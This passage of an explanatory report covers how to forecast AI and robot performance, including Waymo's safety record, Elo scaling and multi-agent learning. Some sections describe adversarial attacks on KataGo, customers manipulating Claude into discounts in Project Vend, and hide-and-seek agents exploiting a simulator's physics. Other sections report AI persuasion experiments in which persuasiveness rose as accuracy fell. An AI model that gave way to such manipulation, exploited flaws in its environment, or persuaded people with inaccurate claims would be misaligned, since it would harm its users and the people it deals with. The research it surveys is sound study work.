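In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks notes that Waymo's human help includes gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. He also reports a belief that robotaxis need remote advice every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure. Without it, outsiders can't forecast how many staff a larger fleet will need or whether that fleet will make money.

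### How forecasts of self-driving cars turned out

Brooks has collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. On 1 January 2018 he published his own forecasts, which he reviews every year. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given date.

The table compares some of these forecasts and more recent ones with the outcomes. *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (SVDaily, 2026) and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) report how many metropolitan areas Waymo served. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives the number of rides, based on data published by California's regulator.

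| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018: a taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in one major city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |
| Brooks, 2018: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | 13 metropolitan areas in September 2026 |
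| Tesla, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Tesla cut the target in November to double its fleet, or about 60 cars |
| Waymo, by the end of 2025: five more US cities in 2026 | Eight more by September |
| Waymo, February 2026: over one million rides a week by the end of 2026 | Due in December; about 357,000 a week in California in September |

The executives were too optimistic. Brooks's record is harder to judge, because a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. He predicted that the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and he can still count that as correct although no such lane exists. One of his few forecasts with a deadline was that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031. He now thinks that forecast is in grave danger of being wrong.

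Brooks's forecast for 2032 was about seven years too pessimistic if remote help is allowed. He disputes this because people assist the cars and Waymo sometimes chooses a different drop-off point from the one he wants. Both objections are reasonable, but there would be less to argue about if the forecast had specified what help was permitted.

Waymo's forecasts about new cities have been much more accurate than the executives' forecasts from 2017, probably because they covered only the next year and a service that already worked elsewhere. Extrapolating from the growth in rides was less reliable. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had grown 25-fold in about two years, to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested they could reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo expected to reach a million only by the end of the year. The number of rides also depends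 on permits, cars and customers, so slower growth in rides doesn't mean the cars were improving more slowly.

### Company data and independent studies

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and the method has passed peer review, but the company's researchers designed the comparison.

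Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024, when driverless-car companies had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 22% qualified or might have qualified.

Researchers counted 64 relevant crashes by Waymo cars without a human driver, over roughly 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Their judgements about which crashes to count are subjective, but the researchers would have had to miss about two-thirds of the relevant crashes for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

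Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a lot between cities. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only crashes with injuries. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used averages for the wider urban area. For injury crashes across all four cities, the IIHS study found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure for those crashes.

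The study isn't fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions from company reports to the federal government. No other company published enough mileage for the researchers to calculate a crash rate. Brooks mentions at least seven accidents by October 2025 in Tesla's original Austin fleet of 30 cars, for example, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove. A company with poor results has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record may be better than that of driverless cars in general.

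### Driving in a chosen area and driving anywhere

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they drive themselves under specified conditions. Level 5 would remove the conditions, and Brooks says no company claims to have reached it. Many people in 2017 expected a family car that could take its owner anywhere, but they got a taxi that works inside a mapped area.

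Waymo's robotaxi service areas are growing quickly. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports another expansion later that month. El Español mentions plans for Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

Waymo can grow this way without getting much closer to being able to drive anywhere, because it chooses where to go next and can leave out the hardest places. Brooks reports that it also pulled back from freeways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, even though it had driven well over 200 million miles. Most of those miles were on city streets, so they were weak evidence about freeway driving.

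The five areas in Waymo's safety data get very little snow. Denver, where the service started in September, gets plenty, so this winter should provide better evidence of how well the cars drive in it. METR's doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's software can't provide that evidence, because owners choose where to switch the software on.

### Household and humanoid robots

Forecasts for humanoid robots resemble the ones that car executives made in 2017. Brooks cites one chief executive's forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, and argues that no technology has ever spread that fast. In January 2026, he wrote that the robots ran for minutes on a battery, couldn't get up after a fall without help and weren't safe to stand near while they walked. Companies' plans for putting them in homes relied on remote operators, so success in homes wouldn't show that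 the robots could do the work on their own.

It is hard to make a humanoid robot both safe and useful at home. Factory robots have an emergency button that cuts the power, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone. Brooks estimates that the danger grows with roughly the cube of a robot's weight, so doubling the weight makes it about eight times as dangerous. Lighter robots are safer but can't help an elderly person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons people want a humanoid at home.

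In mid-2026, Brooks judged that two more of his 2018 forecasts would prove correct: that robots wouldn't give elderly people several kinds of physical help before 2028, or carry packages from a van to inside the front door. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He had also predicted that, before 2026, no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, and he says none has yet. *π0.5*'s robots did put dishes away in unfamiliar homes, but that doesn't show they can cope with stairs and clutter.

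Brooks has a stake in this argument, since his company Robust AI sells a different kind of robot. But some humanoid makers agree with him. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said that the company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. This statement is more persuasive than a rival's criticism because the speaker had good reason to sound optimistic. However, it is nearly a year old, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* and *EgoScale* have since reported better manipulation, though under test conditions.

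### Restricting the task or the place

Simpler robots have worked reliably for years. Brooks says a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. A factory robot from another of his companies had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years nonstop, when its owner shut it down in late 2025. Both examples come from his own companies, and one long-lived robot may not be typical. The maker of a robot vacuum doesn't need 30,000 flawless trials before selling it. The vacuum can get stuck under a sofa every week and still be worth having, because nobody gets hurt and the owner can just pull it out.

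A factory robot does the same job in the same place every day, so yesterday's results are good evidence about tomorrow's. Waymo gets some of this benefit by mapping an area first and driving it many times, which helps explain why forecasts for its next few cities have been better than forecasts of cars that can go anywhere.

The same approach could make the dishwasher robot easier to forecast. Suppose the household in the earlier example washes glasses and pan lids by hand, and that four of the eight one-off failures also involved those items. Only 17 of the 40 failures remain, so the failure rate falls from 4% to 1.7%, and the estimated rate of unseen kinds falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. If the kitchen, the dishes and the software then stay the same, a few hundred more loads would fairly test that forecast. Adding wine glasses later would require a new forecast and probably far more demonstrations,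 since the amount of data needed in the peg-insertion experiments rose steeply with precision.

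## Forecasting agents whose counterparts adapt

The owner of a shopping agent can't stop its counterparts, the people and agents it deals with, from learning, whereas a household can keep its kitchen and dishes the same. Board games are a simpler case because the rules never change, although an agent's success still depends on its opponent. Forecasts of playing strength in these games have worked well.

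### Ratings that rise in a straight line

The Elo ratings mentioned earlier turn wins and losses into one number for each player. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

A rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain. If strength grows as a power α of training compute C, each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 400α points. The expected score then depends only on the ratio of the two players' compute:

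E = 1 / (1 + (C_B/C_A)^α)

Researchers measured how playing strength changes with compute and network size in AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. They trained agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters they rotate. They repeated each training run with six random seeds and rated about 2,000 agents. In both games, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and of network size.

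Jones (2021) had already found a similar line for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The table uses the exponents Neumann and Gros report, including their estimate for Hex.

| What grew | α | Points per tenfold increase | Score against an agent with half as much | Score against an agent with a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
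| Compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Network size, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.88 | 350 | 65% | 88% |
| Compute, Hex | 1.3 | 520 | 71% | 95% |

Connect Four and Pentago have nearly identical exponents, about 0.55, although they differ a lot in length and in the number of possible moves. A forecaster who used 0.55 for every board game would have underestimated the gain from compute in Hex by more than half. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made the networks both deeper and wider.

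The straight lines ended only when agents approached perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest agents came within ten rating points of a program that calculates perfect moves, which confirmed this. A forecaster could therefore know the ceiling in advance, whereas the ceiling of an RL sigmoid has to be estimated from the scores. No program bargains perfectly over the price of a bicycle, so forecasters can't find the ceiling for that task in the same way.

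### When larger networks play worse

The same researchers later found two games in which the trend reversed. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), agents for Checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing game, improved steadily with network size up to a point, then got worse. Reaching perfect play can't explain the reversal, because Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

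The proposed explanation is that a few nearly empty positions at the end of Checkers and Oware games are among the most common in the training data. Players remove pieces in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions. In Connect Four, players add pieces, so games spread out into more and more different positions. In Oware, larger networks evaluated the endings better and the openings worse. The largest network first improved at openings, then lost some of that improvement. Accuracy matters more in the opening, because a mistake there can decide the game, while a simple search can find the right move in most endings.

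The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The pattern is harder to see in Checkers, and removing late positions from the training data didn't fix the problem in Oware. Still, a forecaster who fitted a line to the smaller networks' results would have predicted the wrong direction for the larger ones, even though the rules, the algorithm and the measure stayed the same.

### Why a rating isn't general ability

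The Elo system predicts every match from one rating per player. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. If all three play each other equally often, they get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

The ratings also depend on who plays whom. If A plays mostly against B, it will get a much higher rating than B, but its rating will fall if it then plays many games against C, even though it plays exactly as before. A shopping agent's ranking could likewise depend on which sellers the tester chose, because a stubborn agent may do well against sellers who need cash quickly and badly against sellers who are happy to wait.

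In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned to win almost every game, even at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. Amateurs could easily beat the attacking program but lose to KataGo, so the results form a cycle.

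KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such attacks, and other researchers tried repeated rounds of attack and defence. These defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat it. KataGo's rating predicted its results against ordinary opponents well, but not its results against an opponent that could study it.

A seller with access to a copy of the shopping agent would have the same advantage as the attacker. The seller could try thousands of opening messages in private and use only the one that works best. A forecast of the average discount the agent will get should therefore specify whether sellers can practise against a copy.

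### The argument from chaos

The attacker in Go learned while KataGo stood still. In a market, buyers and sellers can all learn at once, and some researchers argue that this can make their behaviour impossible to predict. The argument runs as follows:

1. When players learn from each other's behaviour, what each does next depends on what the others did before.
2. In many complicated games, this process never settles down and becomes chaotic.
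3. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until two paths have nothing in common, so nobody can predict the path far ahead.
4. Markets are complicated games with many players who learn.
5. Nobody can therefore predict far ahead how agents and people in a market will behave.

The main evidence for chaos comes from simulations of invented games. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave two players 50 possible moves each and drew the payoff for every pair of moves at random. The payoffs then stayed fixed while the players learned. Each player kept a score Q for every move and updated it after each round:

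new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + expected payoff of the move

The chance of choosing a move was proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score and β determines how strongly players favour moves with high scores. The parameter α is the rate at which players forget. For example, suppose a player can make only a low opening offer, with a score of 2, or a moderate one, with a score of 1. The player chooses the low offer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5.

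The outcome depended on memory and on how directly the players competed. If one player's gain was always the other's loss and both forgot quickly, they usually settled on fixed strategies. If they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies often cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex cases, a player would go for long periods almost never using a particular move, then suddenly use it often.

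A player who noticed a simple cycle in play could exploit it. Galla and Farmer argue that this is impossible when play is chaotic and the chaos involves many independent quantities, because no realistic amount of past data would contain a close enough match to the present. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable for any algorithm, but their simulations tested only one kind of learning.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more than two players. They calculated when learning settles on a single outcome in games with very many moves. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, the condition is

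α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The ratio has to exceed 1.6 with two players, 4.9 with ten and 16 with a hundred. With β at 0.05, two players would have to forget about 8% of each score every round, and ten players about 25%. As the number of players grows without limit, the region in which competitive games reliably settle disappears.

The results for large groups rest on theory, because the payoff tables quickly become too large to simulate. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion payoffs. The simulations stopped at five players with four moves each, and the theory was less accurate there than with two players and 50 moves.

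### How far the argument reaches

Real games aren't random, so these simulations are weaker evidence about markets. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) examined games with two players and two moves each. Learning settled down if one move was better whatever the opponent did, or if both players gained by coordinating. It tended to cycle when the players reacted quickly and each player's best reply gave the other a reason to change moves. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch.

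A buyer and a seller who are haggling compete over the price, but both usually prefer a deal to no deal. In the model of Sanders and colleagues, players with partly shared interests and long memories settle on one of several stable outcomes rather than becoming chaotic, and which outcome they reach depends on where they start. A forecaster could then predict that a market will settle without knowing whether sellers will end up adding 5% or 20% to their prices.

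The learning rule is also unrealistic because it gives every player the expected payoff of every move, including moves the player didn't choose. A seller who rejects an offer rarely learns what a counter-offer would have brought. Galla and Farmer note that their settings are roughly within the range that fits people's choices in experiments, but most of those experiments used much simpler games.

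Structure doesn't guarantee stability either. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, studied a large population of drivers who choose between two roads. Economists usually treat such games as models of stability, because a driver who leaves a crowded road benefits everyone still on it. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, the share on the next day is

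x′ = x^(1−σ) / (x^(1−σ) + (1 − x)^(1−σ) · e^(a(x−b)))

Here b is the share at which both roads are equally slow, a is how strongly drivers react, and σ is how quickly they forget.

In one of their examples, b is 40%, a is 35 and there is no forgetting. If 20% of drivers start on the first road, it looks so fast that 99.6% take it the next day. Almost nobody takes it on the third day, and 22% do on the fourth. If 21% had started there instead, 18% would take it on the fourth day, so a one-point difference at the start becomes a four-point difference in the opposite direction.

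Forgetting can remove the chaos. When Bielawski and colleagues set σ to 0.5 in this example, stronger reactions produced at most a regular two-day cycle, which is easy to predict but bad for traffic. In games where b is below one-third or above two-thirds, however, chaos can return at the same σ if drivers react strongly enough.

Averages can also be predictable when daily behaviour isn't. When drivers don't forget, the long-run average share on the first road is exactly b. The first three days of the example, at 20%, 99.6% and almost zero, already average about 40%. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) found that large populations remained chaotic when drivers adjusted how strongly they reacted, but a running average of the difference in travel time between the roads still converged from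 nearly every starting point.

However, a forecaster can't always use both of these results at once. In the two-day cycle with forgetting, the formula puts the average share at about 50%, not 40%. An accurate forecast of average road use can also lead to a badly wrong forecast of travel time, which drivers care about. If the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic, the average driver in the three-day example loses 77% more time than if 40% had taken the first road every day.

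The argument from chaos therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it states. It is a good reason to doubt a forecast of what one seller will ask for on a particular day next spring. It doesn't rule out forecasting the average price over a thousand purchases, but a forecaster has to test whether that average is stable.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can fail even in a system that isn't chaotic if people respond to the forecast or to the agent it describes. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data partly reflect what people expected under the old policy, so a new policy can change the patterns that economists used to predict its effects.

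Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They treat the data as dependent on the model that someone deploys:

risk(θ) = average error of model θ on the data that arise once θ is in use

An ordinary test measures a model's error on data from before deployment, but using the model can change the data. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best choice for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes. If the data change too much, retraining may never converge.

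Suppose a certain kind of used bicycle sells for 500 dollars, and the shopping agent gets 10% off. Sellers then learn to expect discounts and raise their asking price by 40 dollars for every 10% they expect to give away. Each time they do, the developer retrains the agent to bring the price back down to 450 dollars.

| Stage | Asking price | Discount | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is new | $500 | 10% | $450 |
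| Sellers react | $540 | 10% | $486 |
| The developer retrains the agent | $540 | 16.7% | $450 |
| Sellers react again | $567 | 16.7% | $472 |
| Prices settle after many rounds | $600 | 25% | $450 |

After the sellers first react, the agent still gets 10% off, so it meets the standard in the sample forecast. But its owner now saves only 14 dollars on the original price instead of 50. A better measure would compare the price paid with an independent valuation of the bicycle.

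Suppose sellers respond to an AI agent that bargains for buyers by raising the asking price of a bicycle from 500 to 600 dollars. The agent's discount rises from 10% to 25%, but its buyer still pays 450 dollars. Judged by discounts alone, the agent would seem to have become a much better negotiator. Buyers without an agent may have to pay 600 dollars for a bicycle that used to cost 500.

A small trial wouldn't reveal how sellers adapt to the agent. If the agent makes 100 purchases in a large city, few sellers will meet it twice, and it will keep paying about 450 dollars. The developer could measure the reaction by releasing the agent to 1% of buyers in one city, 10% in another and 30% in a third, then comparing asking prices. This comparison might still miss a response to the forecast itself, since sellers who read that agents will soon demand discounts can raise their prices in advance.

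### Persuading people

Sellers also respond to what an agent writes. Researchers have measured this kind of influence most thoroughly in politics, where they can ask thousands of people for their opinions before and after showing them a message.

Early results suggested that AI persuasion would improve slowly. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages written by 24 language models on ten American political issues, in an experiment with 25,982 participants. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably has little left to gain. The researchers concluded that larger models wouldn't make such messages much more persuasive.

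That conclusion applied to single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the next experiments, which used conversations. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 percentage points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size and different only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. If the compute trend held, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size and persuasion had no reliable relationship.

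The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies they tried, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

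A forecaster who extended the 2024 trend would have correctly predicted how model size affects the persuasiveness of single messages, but would have underestimated how persuasive AI could become. Most of the improvement came from changes to the format, the prompt and the later training, which a plot of persuasion against size does not show.

### Tests against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with people who had strong reasons to win. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were writing to a person or an AI. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group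 moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
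| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and earned more when they did well relative to the AI. The best persuaders in most groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect.

The coaching directly tested whether people can adapt. Debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After this, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

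The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups and models, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

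This makes it risky to apply the result to speech. People talk several times faster than these debaters typed, and an AI that spoke 294 words without stopping would probably annoy its listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and note that people might do better or worse face to face.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

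In a follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect on the opinions of participants who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These experiments are good evidence that an AI can out-persuade skilled strangers in a single text conversation, but weaker evidence about haggling. A participant loses nothing by changing her mind about a policy and at most a pound by donating, but a seller who gives in may lose 50 dollars. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test experienced salespeople or negotiators. Nor can the experiments show how people will respond once such messages are common. A seller who gets long, fact-filled messages from 30 shopping agents a day may stop reading them.

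### Agents that run businesses

Simulated markets usually leave out this kind of adaptation. The haggling experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game*, for example, had no human sellers who could swap tips about the buyer. In Vending-Bench, a test Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for months. The best models of the time earned more on average than the one person who tried it, but every model lost track of orders or stopped selling in some runs.

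In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers' messages. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. Most of the customers were curious AI company staff, who probably pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would.

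The shop was a single trial with a model that is now old, so its results aren't a fair estimate of what current agents would earn. But it does show a kind of pressure that the simulation lacked. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench adjusted their purchases to factors such as price and weather, but they didn't try to talk the agent into a staff discount. A developer could add that pressure before launch by paying people for every discount they get out of the agent, then letting them share what worked and try again.

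## Forecasting in open-ended settings

An open-ended setting keeps producing new tasks or strategies, so a forecaster can't just test an agent on a fixed list. For example, a developer who pays people to talk a shop agent into discounts will discover tricks that nobody had listed. Once the agent learns to resist those tricks, people will look for others.

### A definition based on surprise

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness for an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts. An artifact can be an aircraft design, a research paper or the latest version of a game-playing policy. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

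novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

In an open-ended series, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later, but seeing more of the series always makes prediction easier. A television that shows random static fails the first condition, novelty, because the observer soon learns its statistics. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the observer may keep meeting new things but can't use the old channels to predict the next one.

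Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In one example from Hughes and colleagues, a system keeps designing aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs both surprising and instructive. A mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace isn't surprised.

By this definition, a forecaster who stops updating will eventually meet cases that are harder to predict, but the definition doesn't specify how much harder. Suppose the expected error is 0.10 for the next artifact, 0.15 for the one after that, then 0.175, and keeps rising towards 0.20. If the error depends only on how far ahead the forecaster is predicting, this system meets both conditions, even though the expected error never reaches 0.20. In another open-ended system, the error might grow by 0.10 with every step, without limit.

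The definition also leaves open whether totals and averages are predictable, because novelty depends on which features the observer tries to predict. A student may know that a laboratory will publish about 40 papers next year without being able to guess what it will discover. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example of an oracle that plays Go perfectly. If it predicts only how often AlphaZero will beat it, no version of AlphaZero is ever novel to the oracle.

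An agent's average success rate across tasks depends on how common each task is, so no single average is correct without those proportions. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes open-ended reinforcement learning as training in which the developer knows the set of possible environments, but the distribution of environments the agent will face is unknown or doesn't exist. If a robot succeeds with 90% of plates and 40% of glasses, its average is 80% in a home where four-fifths of these items are plates, and 50% in a home where one-fifth are.

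### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The play area contained boxes and ramps that agents could grab and lock in place. At each time step, hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. The agents learned to use the objects even though they got no reward for doing so.

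| Stage | New strategy | Total games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts out of boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb into the forts using ramps | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far from the fort | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the fort | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later |

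Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Seekers got past it by exploiting the simulator's physics. An agent could propel itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box and gripping it could move the box too. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then "surfed" the box to the fort and jumped in.

The fifth stage came about 270 million games after the fourth, more than twice as many games as the agents had played to reach the fourth. A forecaster watching for new strategies could easily have concluded that there would be no more. The rewards would not have helped much, because the two teams' rewards cancelled out, apart from penalties for leaving the area, so their total was predictable but uninformative. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time to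 lock them all.

Other features were easier to predict after the first run. The same sequence of strategies appeared fairly reliably as long as the researchers varied the walls, objects and starting positions. Without walls, agents reached only four stages. Without walls and with only one agent per team, they reached two. Someone who had seen these results could have used them to make a reasonable forecast for a new run in a similar environment, which fits the learnability condition.

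Small changes to the game could still produce a different kind of result. In one variant, hiders also earned rewards for eating food that kept reappearing at random places in a central square. They could get the most food by building a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the play area's, they learned to do this after about 15 billion samples of experience. At one-fifth, it took 45 billion. Extending those two results with a power law gives a forecast of about 170 billion samples at one-quarter. At that size, however, the hiders ended up ignoring the food and building a small fort for themselves. Two points are a weak basis for any curve, but the bigger problem is that the forecast applied only if the hiders kept trying to build the large fort.

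In another variant, hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but before the seekers could move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

The number of strategies the agents had discovered was also a poor guide to their other abilities. Training on hide-and-seek gave agents a small advantage on three of five tests of memory, navigation and construction. Agents from the first stage were much better at counting hidden objects than agents from any later stage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the game probably has no seventh stage, so it is open-ended only for a limited time.

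### The Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) generated tasks automatically to create variety. Its simulated world, XLand 2.0, allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the main agent trained on a pool of 25 billion. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, some of them hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear.

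The agent, called AdA, got between one and six attempts at each training task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could learn which objects to combine without any change to its parameters. The training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

The researchers then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's median score improved with practice about as fast as people's. The people complained of lag, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to them.

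Average performance changed predictably with scale. On suitable logarithmic axes, the median score rose in a roughly straight line as the main network grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and it rose similarly with the length of the agent's memory. A larger pool of tasks also improved performance, especially for larger models. However, these results covered only a 44-fold range of network sizes, and the team did not use the trend to predict how an untested model would perform.

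Results on individual tasks didn't always follow the average. People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, in which a player has to use one object to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so a forecaster might have expected this failure after inspecting the task generator, but not from the average score alone. On another task, AdA succeeded and people failed, probably because the controls were too demanding for them.

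AdA's training also limited how long it could keep improving with practice. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training, because its network and the richness of its tasks were limited. The number of possible tasks is therefore a poor measure of how long a system will keep surprising people. Many of AdA's 10⁴⁰ possible tasks may differ only in ways that require no new skill.

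### Agents that set their own tasks

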